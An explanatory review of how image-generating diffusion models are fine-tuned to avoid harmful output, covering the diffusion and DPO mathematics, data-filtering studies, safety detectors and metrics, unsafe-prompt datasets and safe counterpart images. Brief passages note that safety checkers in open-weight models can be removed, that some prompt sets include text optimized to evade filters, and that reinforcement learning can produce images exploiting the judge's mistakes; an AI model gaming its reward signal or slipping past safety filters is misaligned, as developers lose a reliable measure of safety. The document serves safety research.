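# Safety preference data and preference optimization for image-generating diffusion models

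## How image generators are trained on safe and unsafe pairs

Safety preference optimization fine-tunes an image generator to produce a harmless image even when the prompt asks for a harmful one. The training data are pairs of images for the same prompt, with the safe image labeled as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. The two images should match in everything except the harm. For a prompt about a stabbing in a kitchen, the rejected image might show the wound, and the preferred image might show the same two people cooking in the same kitchen.

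The method comes from language models, where developers use people's choices between two answers to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. Most of the work on images uses Stable Diffusion, a family of generators whose weights anyone can download.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that makes an image by removing noise in steps, with a text prompt as its guide. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts from a real image and adds Gaussian noise to it over many small steps, 1,000 of them in their experiments. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because many small Gaussian steps add up to one large one. The noisy image at step $t$ is

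$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives. With the settings of Ho and colleagues it is almost 1 at the first step and about 0.00004 at the last, which leaves practically nothing but noise.

The denoiser is the part of the model that predicts this noise. It is either a U-Net (a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again) or a transformer. It receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and it outputs a guess at $\epsilon$. The noise-prediction loss is the squared distance between the guess and the truth:

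$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Each training step takes an image and its caption, picks $t$ at random, draws noise, mixes the image and noise by the formula above, and adjusts the denoiser's weights $\theta$ to improve its guess. Ho and colleagues derived the loss from a bound on the probability that the model gives to the training images. They dropped the factors that weighted the steps differently, because the images came out better without them. The resulting loss is still approximately linked to probability. If the denoiser has a low error on an image, the model gives that image a relatively high probability, and preference training depends on this link.

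To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts a small part of the noise the denoiser predicts, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed latent space instead of on pixels, which saves computation while keeping quality high, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*.

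A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that the denoiser takes as input. Many models use the text encoder from CLIP, a network trained to place images and their captions close together in one vector space.

The prompt's pull on the image is often too weak, and nearly every system strengthens it with classifier-free guidance, the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they delete the prompt at random for some of the images, so that one network can predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation they combine the two predictions:

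$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

A larger $w$ pushes the image further towards what the prompt adds, which improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. The same arithmetic can push an image away from an unwanted text such as "nudity". This is the basis of inference-time guidance, a family of safety methods that do not change the model's weights.

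### Why developers train safety into the weights

A company that runs its own image service can check prompts before generation and images afterward. Such filters do little for a model with public weights, because the user runs the code and can delete the check. Stable Diffusion comes with such a safety checker. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tried prompts on the website lexica.art that they knew the checker would block, and the site generated the images, apparently without restriction.

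The checker is inaccurate as well as removable. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators agreed on labels for 400 generated images, and the checker matched those labels on 59.0% of the images. A moderation API, the most accurate of the three tools compared, matched them on 89.2%.

Developers could instead clean the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web. The first stage used more than 2.32 billion image-caption pairs. LAION's creators labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, partly to help safety research. According to Schramowski and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's developers kept them too.

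Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, call filtering infeasible for data on this scale, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, call full control over such datasets nearly impossible. Cost is now a weaker objection. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, labelled 7.94 million images with an automatic classifier in about 370 GPU-hours. At that rate, 2.32 billion images would take about 108,000 GPU-hours, which would be expensive but affordable for a big developer. It is less clear how much safer filtering would make the models, which Friedrich and colleagues set out to measure.

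### What filtering the training data achieves

The researchers trained the same text-to-image model from scratch on seven datasets. They kept the architecture, settings and number of training steps fixed, and varied only the size of the dataset and its share of unsafe images. The model is a flow-matching transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, closely related to the models described above. They used LlavaGuard, a vision-language classifier, to identify unsafe training images. They then generated 10,000 images with each trained model, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from what the paper calls adversarial prompts, which cover nine categories of harm. They classified these images with LlavaGuard too, and used three other classifiers to check that the pattern of results held.

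The four datasets of about 8 million images gave these shares of unsafe output:

| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (the corpus as collected) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Models trained on a larger share of unsafe data produced more unsafe images, but the increase was small once that share passed 5%. With harmless prompts, about 1% of images were flagged regardless of the training data.

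The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Removing a fixed fraction of the unsafe images worked equally well at both dataset sizes. The type of unsafe image also mattered. Unsafe output was 4.1 percentage points higher for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images than for the model trained on none. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of those points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8.

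Filtering did not measurably worsen any of the usual quality scores, but it removed only part of the risk. The paper's main estimate is a reduction of about 35% on adversarial prompts, comparing the clean dataset with the 5% dataset, which Friedrich and colleagues built by duplicating unsafe images. Compared with the corpus as they found it, the risk fell from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth.

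Stricter filtering hardly reduces the remaining unsafe output. In one test, the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7% of the supposedly clean pool, and the new model still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time. The main datasets consisted of synthetic images, mostly from FLUX and Midjourney, so the researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web. That model produced unsafe images more often, 23.1% of the time. The smaller dataset does not explain the increase, because a model trained on half as many synthetic images had a rate of 15.3%.

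Their explanation is that the denoiser composes unsafe images out of safe parts. A model that can draw knives, people and red liquid has most of what it needs to depict a stabbing. They inferred this by elimination and did not observe it directly. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, which is safety-trained, lowered the floor to 9.6%, so the encoder clearly contributes. Yet when they removed the direction in the original encoder's vectors that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, the rate did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after).

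Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the 0% model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the fine-tuning raised the measured rate simply by making the model more capable and its images more realistic. Whatever the cause, training on safe images alone did not make the model safer. Safe images contain no information about what to avoid, which a preference pair provides through its rejected image.

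The study covers only one architecture and does not test reinforcement learning or other training objectives such as preference losses, which matters for later comparisons. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Across five runs per dataset, the 95% interval was 16.7% to 18.8% for the 0% model and 21.5% to 22.1% for the 1.2% model. The intervals do not overlap, and their midpoints are about 4 points apart, the same gap as in the table.

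### From a preference to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most common way to train on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO.

The derivation begins with an assumption about where preferences come from. Suppose that each image $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,c)$, for the prompt $c$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the preferred image $x^+$ beats the rejected image $x^-$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

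$$p(x^+ \succ x^- \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^+,c) - r(x^-,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

The older approach fits a separate network to these rewards and then trains the generator to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

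Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution of images differs from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the generator could end up producing only a handful of images that score well.

This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

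$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible image, so computing it is out of the question. The trick in DPO is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

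The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(c)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains no separate reward at all. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in the place of $p^*$ and asking it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid c)}\right)$$

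A language model can compute these probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, but a diffusion model cannot, because an image's probability is a sum over the countless denoising paths that could have produced it. Diffusion-DPO instead assigns the reward to the whole path, whose log-ratio splits into one term per step. Each step is a Gaussian of fixed width, so its log-probability reduces to a squared distance, which is, up to a weight, the denoiser's squared error in predicting the noise. Diffusion-DPO then makes two approximations. It substitutes ordinary noising of the finished image for the model's own paths, and it uses Jensen's inequality to train on one random step at a time, which minimizes an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.

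Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$ of the model in training on a noised copy of image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's error on the same copy. The loss, in the arrangement that Liu and colleagues use, is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\,(e_\theta(x^+) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)) - (e_\theta(x^-) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

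with constants such as the number of steps folded into $\beta$. (The version that Park and colleagues print has a plus sign before the reference error on the rejected image. This looks like a slip, since their explanation just below it has a minus.) The loss falls when the model gets better than the reference at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one. In safety training the prompt $c$ is usually the harmful request, though Liu and colleagues add a second term with a harmless prompt.

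At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. As an invented example, suppose the reference model's error is 0.104 on the safe image and 0.108 on the unsafe one, and that training lowers the model's error on the safe image to 0.100 and raises its error on the unsafe one to 0.112. The differences are now −0.004 and +0.004, so the bracket is $-0.004 - 0.004 = -0.008$. With $\beta = 500$, the sigmoid's argument is $-500 \times (-0.008) = 4$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(4) \approx 0.018$.

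Shifts of less than 4% in each error reduced the loss nearly to zero. The pair also now has less effect on the model's weights, because its gradient includes the factor $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the sigmoid's argument, and this factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a simpler version without it could make their language models degenerate.

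Developers rarely let this loss change every weight in the model. A common choice is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. Park and colleagues use a rank of 32 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which cuts the trainable numbers for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix from 1,048,576 to 65,536. Liu and colleagues train a separate LoRA, which they call a safety expert, for each category of harm, and then combine the experts into one.

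Users can remove a LoRA stored in a separate file as easily as they can remove a filter. Safety training stays in the downloaded model only if the developer adds the LoRA's update $BA$ to the model's weights $W$ and publishes the sum. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the change hard to undo.

### Reinforcement learning as the other route

Reinforcement learning needs no pairs. The model generates images during training, a classifier or another judge gives each one a safety reward, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Lamba and colleagues describe denoising as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the current noisy image, the action is the next denoising step, and the reward arrives only when the image is complete. This makes it hard to tell which steps raised or lowered the reward, a problem that policy-gradient methods address. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026)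 used reinforcement learning with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reports that detections of nude body parts fell from 646 to 15 on a standard set of prompts. It also warns that suppression this strict may carry over poorly to related subjects. Pairs specify the safe alternative in advance, whereas a reward lets the model produce any image that scores well, including images that exploit the judge's mistakes.

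### How researchers measure harm and quality

Two automatic detectors produce most of the safety figures in this field. One of them, Q16, is trained to detect inappropriate content in general. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that Q16 computes an image's CLIP vector and finds the closest match in a fixed set of learned vectors, some representing safe content and others unsafe content. Q16 flags too many images, including, as Schramowski and colleagues found, some from which most of the offending content was already gone. Because its training was so general, it also detects nudity poorly, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it only for other kinds of harm.

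Q16's average scores are more reliable than its classifications of single images. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), violence scores from Q16 and the vision-language model GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.943 across models and settings.

NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers choose the score above which a detection counts, often 0.6, although *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* raises it to 0.8 to reduce false alarms. Missed nudity is also common. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nude detector, apparently NudeNet, which missed 21% and 25% of the nudity in two sets of real images and 12% in a set of generated images. NudeNet results are easy to misread because they may give either the share of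 images with a detection or the total number of detections, which can include several from one image.

Inappropriate probability (IP) is the share of generated images that the detectors flag, normally those flagged by either Q16 or NudeNet. It does not measure severity, and its definition has changed over time. Schramowski and colleagues, who introduced the combined measure, used NudeNet to flag only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine classes of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and belly, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach can raise the score. IP figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

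IP also counts some harmless images as inappropriate, so it stays above zero even when a model produces nothing harmful. Schramowski and colleagues estimated Q16's false positive rate at about 9%, the overall IP that remained under their strongest setting. Liu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.06 on COCO, a set of captions for everyday photographs. A method that lowers IP from 0.10 to 0.07 may therefore have removed very little harm.

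These tests usually use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Schramowski and colleagues searched lexica.art, a collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users, for 26 keywords and kept up to 250 results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts, 39% were inappropriate. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language, so a list of forbidden words would stop few of them. Because the prompts come from ordinary users, I2P doesn't test deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard.

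A low flag rate can also mean that the model is broken and outputs only grey blurs, which detectors won't flag. Researchers therefore report quality scores alongside safety scores. One is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. To compute it, they run a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, fit a Gaussian to the features of each set, and measure the distance between the two Gaussians.

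FID can improve even when images become less varied. When Friedrich and colleagues cut their training set from 8 million images to 100,000, FID improved slightly, from 27.9 to 26.5, but a distance based on another vision network, DINO, roughly doubled on their test prompts, which suggests the images had become less diverse. FID can also differ from human ratings. Schramowski and colleagues' strongest safety setting worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, but people rated its images as good as or better than the originals in 63.6% of comparisons.

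CLIPScore measures how well an image fits its prompt by computing the similarity between their CLIP vectors. Because it compares the image and the prompt as wholes, an image can still score well if it shows three dogs instead of the two in the prompt, or swaps the colours of two objects.

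## Finding prompts that produce unsafe images

Preference training and reinforcement learning both need prompts that make the original model produce harmful images. If the rejected image in a preference pair is harmless, the pair trains the model to avoid harmless content.

Developers check their prompts by generating images from them and counting how many the detectors flag. The flagged share is the prompts' yield, which equals the untreated model's IP on those prompts.

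A prompt's wording is a poor predictor of whether it will produce unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how toxic an I2P prompt sounds and how often its images are inappropriate. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "japanese body". NudeNet detected exposed genitalia in 35% of the images on average, but in more than 75% of those for Japan. The training data had the same skew. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. A team that collects only prompts with harmful words will miss prompts like this.

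### Prompts from people

I2P avoids that problem because Schramowski and colleagues chose prompts by the pictures they had produced, regardless of wording. They searched the website Lexica, which returns pictures whose CLIP vectors lie close to that of the search phrase. Prompts chosen this way are likely but not certain to produce inappropriate images, so the researchers generated ten images per prompt and published the estimated share of inappropriate ones alongside each prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

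Yiting Qu and colleagues (2023) assembled a smaller set, Unsafe Diffusion, from three sources. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists 500 sentences from the anonymous message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica, and 30 prompts that Qu and colleagues made by inserting phrases into a fixed template. These add up to 934, although Liu and colleagues count 932. People on 4chan were not writing for an image generator, so Qu and colleagues kept toxic sentences that were structured like photo captions. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, they then generated images from these sentences and kept the 500 that best matched their images, as measured by BLIP, a model that compares pictures with text.

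User logs offer far more prompts. *DiffusionDB* (2022) collected 14 million images and their prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) reports that 1.8 million of the prompts are unique. DiffusionDB includes scores for how likely each prompt and image is to be unsafe, which makes filtering easier. The people who wrote the prompts had access to Stable Diffusion before its public release and were probably enthusiasts, so their prompts may differ from those of ordinary users. Prompts that work well on one model may also work less well on another.

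Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, filtered these logs for their dataset LibraAlign. They started from 634 harmful concepts in seven categories and used GPT-4 to pick out harmful prompts from DiffusionDB and I2P. They then generated images with several models and random seeds for variety. They also tested their trained model on I2P, and their description of the data doesn't mention excluding the test prompts from training. Their I2P results may therefore overstate how well the training works on new prompts.

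For *DETONATE*, Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues used keywords for race, gender and disability to select about 25,000 posts from English hate-speech datasets, then entered them as image prompts. Because a hateful post may not describe anything visible, they generated ten images for each and had two people judge whether at least half showed explicit hate. The judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.9.

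Both images in a DETONATE pair come from the same prompt, so a useful prompt has to produce both hateful and harmless images. The dataset has about 100,000 pairs, or four per prompt. The paper also reports testing on 25,000 held-out prompts, about as many as the whole dataset contains, so it is unclear how much the training and test prompts overlap.

### Prompts from language models

A language model can write prompts for any harm that a developer can name. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built the CoPro (Concepts and Prompts) dataset this way in *Latent Guard*. They listed 723 harmful concepts, such as "murder", and had the language model Mixtral 8x7B write unsafe prompts for each one. Mixtral then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm, turning "a man gets murdered" into "a man gets kissed".

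CoPro contains 226,104 prompts, but only a quarter (56,526) are original unsafe prompts. The rest are safe rewrites of those prompts, versions that use a synonym for the concept, and versions with text optimized to evade filters. The researchers wanted to train a filter that reads prompts and needs no images, so it mattered little to them whether a prompt about an alcoholic holding an empty bottle would produce an image that a detector flags.

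It matters a great deal for preference pairs. When the six researchers behind *Latent Guard* developed AlignGuard with three new colleagues, they found that CoPro's yield was too low and built CoProV2 to replace it. They kept the 723 concepts, which fall into the same seven categories as I2P, and wrote new prompts in these steps:

1. A language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, receives a concept and writes ten captions of at most 15 words. Each caption must contain the exact concept word and must be offensive, violent or sexual. If the word has an innocent meaning as well, the model must use the harmful one. The instructions include good and bad examples. For "gun", a gun beside a puddle of blood is good, and children playing with toy guns is bad.
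2. The language model rewrites each caption as a safe one.
3. The image generator that the team wants to make safer draws both captions, which gives the two images of a pair.

The result is 23,690 pairs, or about 33 per concept. Liu and colleagues use 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

The paper describes the safe prompts as minimal edits, but under its supplementary instructions the language model must turn the core idea into a "very positive statement", which may be the opposite of the original. The instructions don't require the model to keep the people, the place or the composition, so some safe prompts may differ from their unsafe partners in much more than the harm.

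Liu and colleagues compared the yields of five prompt sets, using Q16 and NudeNet for all of them. At one image per prompt, their IP figures translate into these numbers of flagged images:

| Prompt set | Source of the prompts | Prompts | IP | Flagged per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (harmless captions) | People | 3,000 | 0.06 | 60 |
| CoPro | Language model | 56,526 | 0.23 | 230 |
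| I2P | People | 4,703 | 0.36 | 360 |
| CoProV2 | Language model | 23,690 | 0.43 | 430 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | Mostly people | 932 | 0.47 | 470 |

CoProV2 produces 200 more flagged images per 1,000 prompts than CoPro. If false alarms are as common on both datasets as they are on COCO, the number of images that are actually unsafe is closer to 370 for CoProV2 and 170 for CoPro, a little more than twice as many for CoProV2.

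Liu and colleagues blame CoPro's low yield on the language model that wrote its prompts. However, they changed both the model and its instructions, and the new instructions require offensive text in every case, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

CoPro is so much larger than CoProV2 that it would still give more flagged images in total, about 13,000 compared with 10,200. A team could generate an image for every CoPro prompt and discard the ones that no detector flags. To get 10,000 flagged images, however, the team would have to generate about 43,500 images with CoPro, compared with 23,300 with CoProV2.

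Such filtering would help CoProV2 too. At an IP of 0.43, the detectors don't flag about 570 of every 1,000 images generated from its unsafe prompts. Some of those are harmful images that the detectors missed, but many are probably harmless. Liu and colleagues describe no step that removes the harmless images, so both images may be harmless in a large share of their pairs.

CoProV2 prompts produce unsafe images at nearly the same rate across versions of Stable Diffusion. On the 8,000 test prompts, the untreated models had an IP of 0.51 for versions 1.5 and 2.1 and 0.49 for XL. IP on I2P prompts varied slightly more, from 0.36 for version 1.5 to 0.31 for XL. These models are closely related, and a different kind of generator could respond differently.

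*SafetyBPO* uses more detailed prompts. For each concept, a language model lists typical settings, visual attributes, and actions or relationships, then combines them into one scene. For "riot", it might list a street at night, broken glass, and a crowd charging at police. The language model also drafts four safe rewrites and keeps the best. It varies the wording of each pair so that the image generator does not overfit to a few phrasings. The supplementary material does not report a yield for these prompts or test the templates separately, so the benefit of the added detail is unknown.

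*SafeDiffusion-R1* focuses on nudity. Its training set has more than 1,900 nudity prompts, which the researchers wrote with the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about things like counting and placing objects. The dataset contains only prompts, since reinforcement learning doesn't need preference pairs. The nudity detector NudeNet gave Stable Diffusion 1.4's images from the nudity prompts a mean unsafe score of 0.99 out of 1. Prompts that reliably produce unsafe images are easier to find for nudity than for a harm like harassment, which depends on how people in a scene relate to each other.

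### How many prompts are enough

Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on random parts of CoProV2 to see whether more data helps. The untreated model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had an IP of 0.51 and a CLIPScore of 33.52.

| Share of the data | Training pairs (approx.) | IP | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,570 | 0.10 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 3,920 | 0.16 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 7,850 | 0.17 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 15,690 | 0.07 | 32.32 |

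The paper reports that performance falls as the dataset shrinks and concludes that larger datasets would be better still. But its results do not show a steady trend, since the model trained on 10% of the data was safer than those trained on 25% and 50%. With 8,000 test prompts, chance differences between test images would move these figures by less than 0.01, so the uneven trend must come from the training runs.

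One possibility is that results vary considerably from run to run. There is a hint of this in the paper's supplement, which reports an IP of 0.16 for the default $\beta$ of 5,000, although the main result with that value is 0.07. The table also reports only a single run for each amount of data.

The CLIPScores are also odd. They stay near 27.3 for the three smaller datasets, then jump by five points for the full one. This doesn't look like gradual improvement, and some other setting may have changed between the full run and the rest. The safest reading is that training on about 1,570 pairs was enough to remove most of the flagged images, but made images match their prompts clearly less well. It is unclear whether 15,690 pairs are really better, or whether 50,000 would be better still.

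Training prompts may not need to cover as many unsafe concepts as the long concept lists do. *SafeDiffusion-R1* trained only on nudity and harmless prompts, yet the share of I2P images that Q16 flagged fell in all seven categories, including from 46.3% to 17.3% for violence and from 44.2% to 16.0% for hate. Liu and colleagues also found that training on one category at a time reduced unsafe images in others. They suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm.

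The spillover is not guaranteed. A version of *SafeDiffusion-R1* with a different reward produced even less nudity, but Q16 still flagged 33.4% of its I2P images overall. Its harassment rate was 39.6%, slightly worse than the untreated model's 37.5%. Developers concerned about harassment still need to test for it and probably train on it.

### What the prompt sets leave out

Machine-written prompts differ in style from those people type. CoProV2 prompts are short, grammatical sentences that name the harm explicitly, while I2P prompts are longer on average and often harmless in wording. *Latent Guard* provides a simple measure of this difference with a filter that looks for the listed concept words. The filter classified 80.5% of CoPro's ordinary test prompts correctly, but only 48.5% of a mixture of I2P prompts and COCO captions.

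The difference in style seems to limit how well the training carries over. AlignGuard reduced IP by 86% on the CoProV2 test prompts, from 0.51 to 0.07. The reduction was 85% on 8,000 further prompts about 200 concepts absent from training, but 69% on both I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. The training carried over much better to new concepts than to prompts from people, although those prompts also differ in content. This is a good reason to mix real user prompts into the training data and to report results on both kinds of prompt.

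The choice of categories leaves gaps too. CoPro, CoProV2 and LibraAlign each use seven categories, much like I2P's. Schramowski and colleagues warned that their seven I2P categories don't cover everything inappropriate, and that what counts as inappropriate differs between cultures and keeps changing. None of the seven is about deception, so a believable picture of a politician taking a bribe could pass as safe. DETONATE covers hate in more depth, but only for race, gender and disability, so it omits religion, for example.

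English dominates at every stage. Stable Diffusion's main training set contains English captions, DETONATE draws on English posts, and the instructions for CoProV2 and *SafetyBPO* are in English. Safety results on these prompts are weak evidence of how safely a generator responds to Hindi or Arabic prompts, because slurs, symbols and taboos differ in those languages.

Some material cannot lawfully enter a training set. Many countries make it a crime to create sexual images of children, even synthetic ones, and a research purpose may be no defense. A team therefore cannot generate these images to use as the rejected half of a preference pair, or to measure how often a prompt produces them. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the model would have to generate the images before it could learn to avoid them.

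For child abuse imagery, methods that work from text alone have an advantage because they need no example images. Developers can train a prompt filter on sentences, and the inference-time guidance of Schramowski and colleagues needs only a written list of things to avoid, which includes child abuse. Developers can also train on lawful images of adults and hope that the suppression of nudity carries over to images of children, but they cannot check this by generating such images.

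## Making a safe counterpart for each unsafe image

Once a team has prompts that reliably produce harmful images, it needs a harmless image to pair with each harmful one. This safe counterpart determines what the model unlearns, because Diffusion-DPO trains the model away from everything that distinguishes the harmful image from the safe one, including differences unrelated to the harm.

### How the pair defines the harm

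Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a naked woman in a forest. A model trained only to avoid this picture could also lose its ability to draw women and forests. If the preferred image shows the same woman in the same forest, but dressed, the two images differ only in the nudity, so training has nothing else to remove.

The loss shows why this works. At the start of training, its gradient is

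$$\nabla L = \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla e_\theta(x^+) - \nabla e_\theta(x^-)\right]$$

where $e_\theta$ is the denoiser's squared error, summed over every part of the image. Suppose both images receive the same noise. Wherever the images match, the denoiser sees the same noisy input and makes nearly the same error, so the two gradients almost cancel. (They don't cancel exactly, because the denoiser looks at the whole image when it predicts each part.) What remains comes from the parts that differ, so training lowers the error on the clothes and raises it on the bare skin. If the forest in one image becomes a bedroom in the other, training also pushes the model away from forests.

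Some content, such as a church, has no obvious counterpart. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore dropped the preferred image from the loss when they removed objects such as churches and parachutes from models that make an image in only a few steps. They relied instead on a second term that keeps the model's output for other objects close to the original model's. Across ten objects, the share of images in which a classifier recognized the target fell from 64.1% to zero, while accuracy on the other objects fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%.

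A model can therefore unlearn something without pairs, as long as training explicitly protects other content. That was easy here because the researchers had a short list of other objects to keep. Listing everything worth keeping in a scene of harassment would be harder, because most of the content is ordinary people in ordinary places.

### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest way to make a counterpart is to rewrite the harmful prompt and generate a second image from scratch, as Liu and colleagues do for AlignGuard. They instruct a language model to write a very positive version of the prompt. Given the invented prompt "a man stabs another man in a narrow kitchen with blue tiles", it might write "two friends share a joyful meal in a sunny kitchen". The generator then draws a new scene, in which the tiles may be white, the men older and sitting down, and the camera further away. Within this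 one pair, training treats all of these differences as part of the harm, along with the stabbing.

Random changes should largely average out over thousands of pairs. If the tiles are as likely to turn from blue to white as from white to blue, the model learns no preference for either color. But if the rewritten prompts usually add sunshine and smiles, the change is systematic, and the model learns to avoid gloomy light and serious faces as well as violence.

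This may be why AlignGuard works despite its loosely matched pairs. When Liu and colleagues compared images from before and after training, the safe versions often kept the layout of the unsafe ones, and in one example a man's pose. They credit the pairs for this, but they show only selected examples and do not measure it.

Stricter rewriting reduces the drift. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* uses pairs of prompts to steer a model during generation, but its rules would suit preference data too:

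1. Find the phrase that carries the risk, using the prompt and its harm category.
2. If the risk sits in one phrase, replace only that phrase. Otherwise, rewrite the prompt cautiously and keep its context.
3. Discard the pair if the new prompt is still unsafe, introduces a different kind of harm, or changes the main harmless content.

Under these rules, the invented prompt might become "a man cooks with another man in a narrow kitchen with blue tiles". The second image should show a similar kitchen, but not the same one, because a prompt leaves most of an image unspecified. Park and colleagues give an example where replacing the unsafe words changed unrelated parts of the picture. Ruan and colleagues object that even a small edit, such as "nude woman" to "woman", can change the image drastically. They argue that a model trained on such pairs learns to give up quality and prompt following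 for safety.

### Starting from the unsafe image

Both of these teams avoid the problem by making the safe image out of the unsafe one. Park and colleagues' method, DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization), uses SDEdit, an editing technique that partly noises an image and then denoises it with new instructions. For nudity, they proceed as follows:

1. Generate an unsafe image from the prompt "naked".
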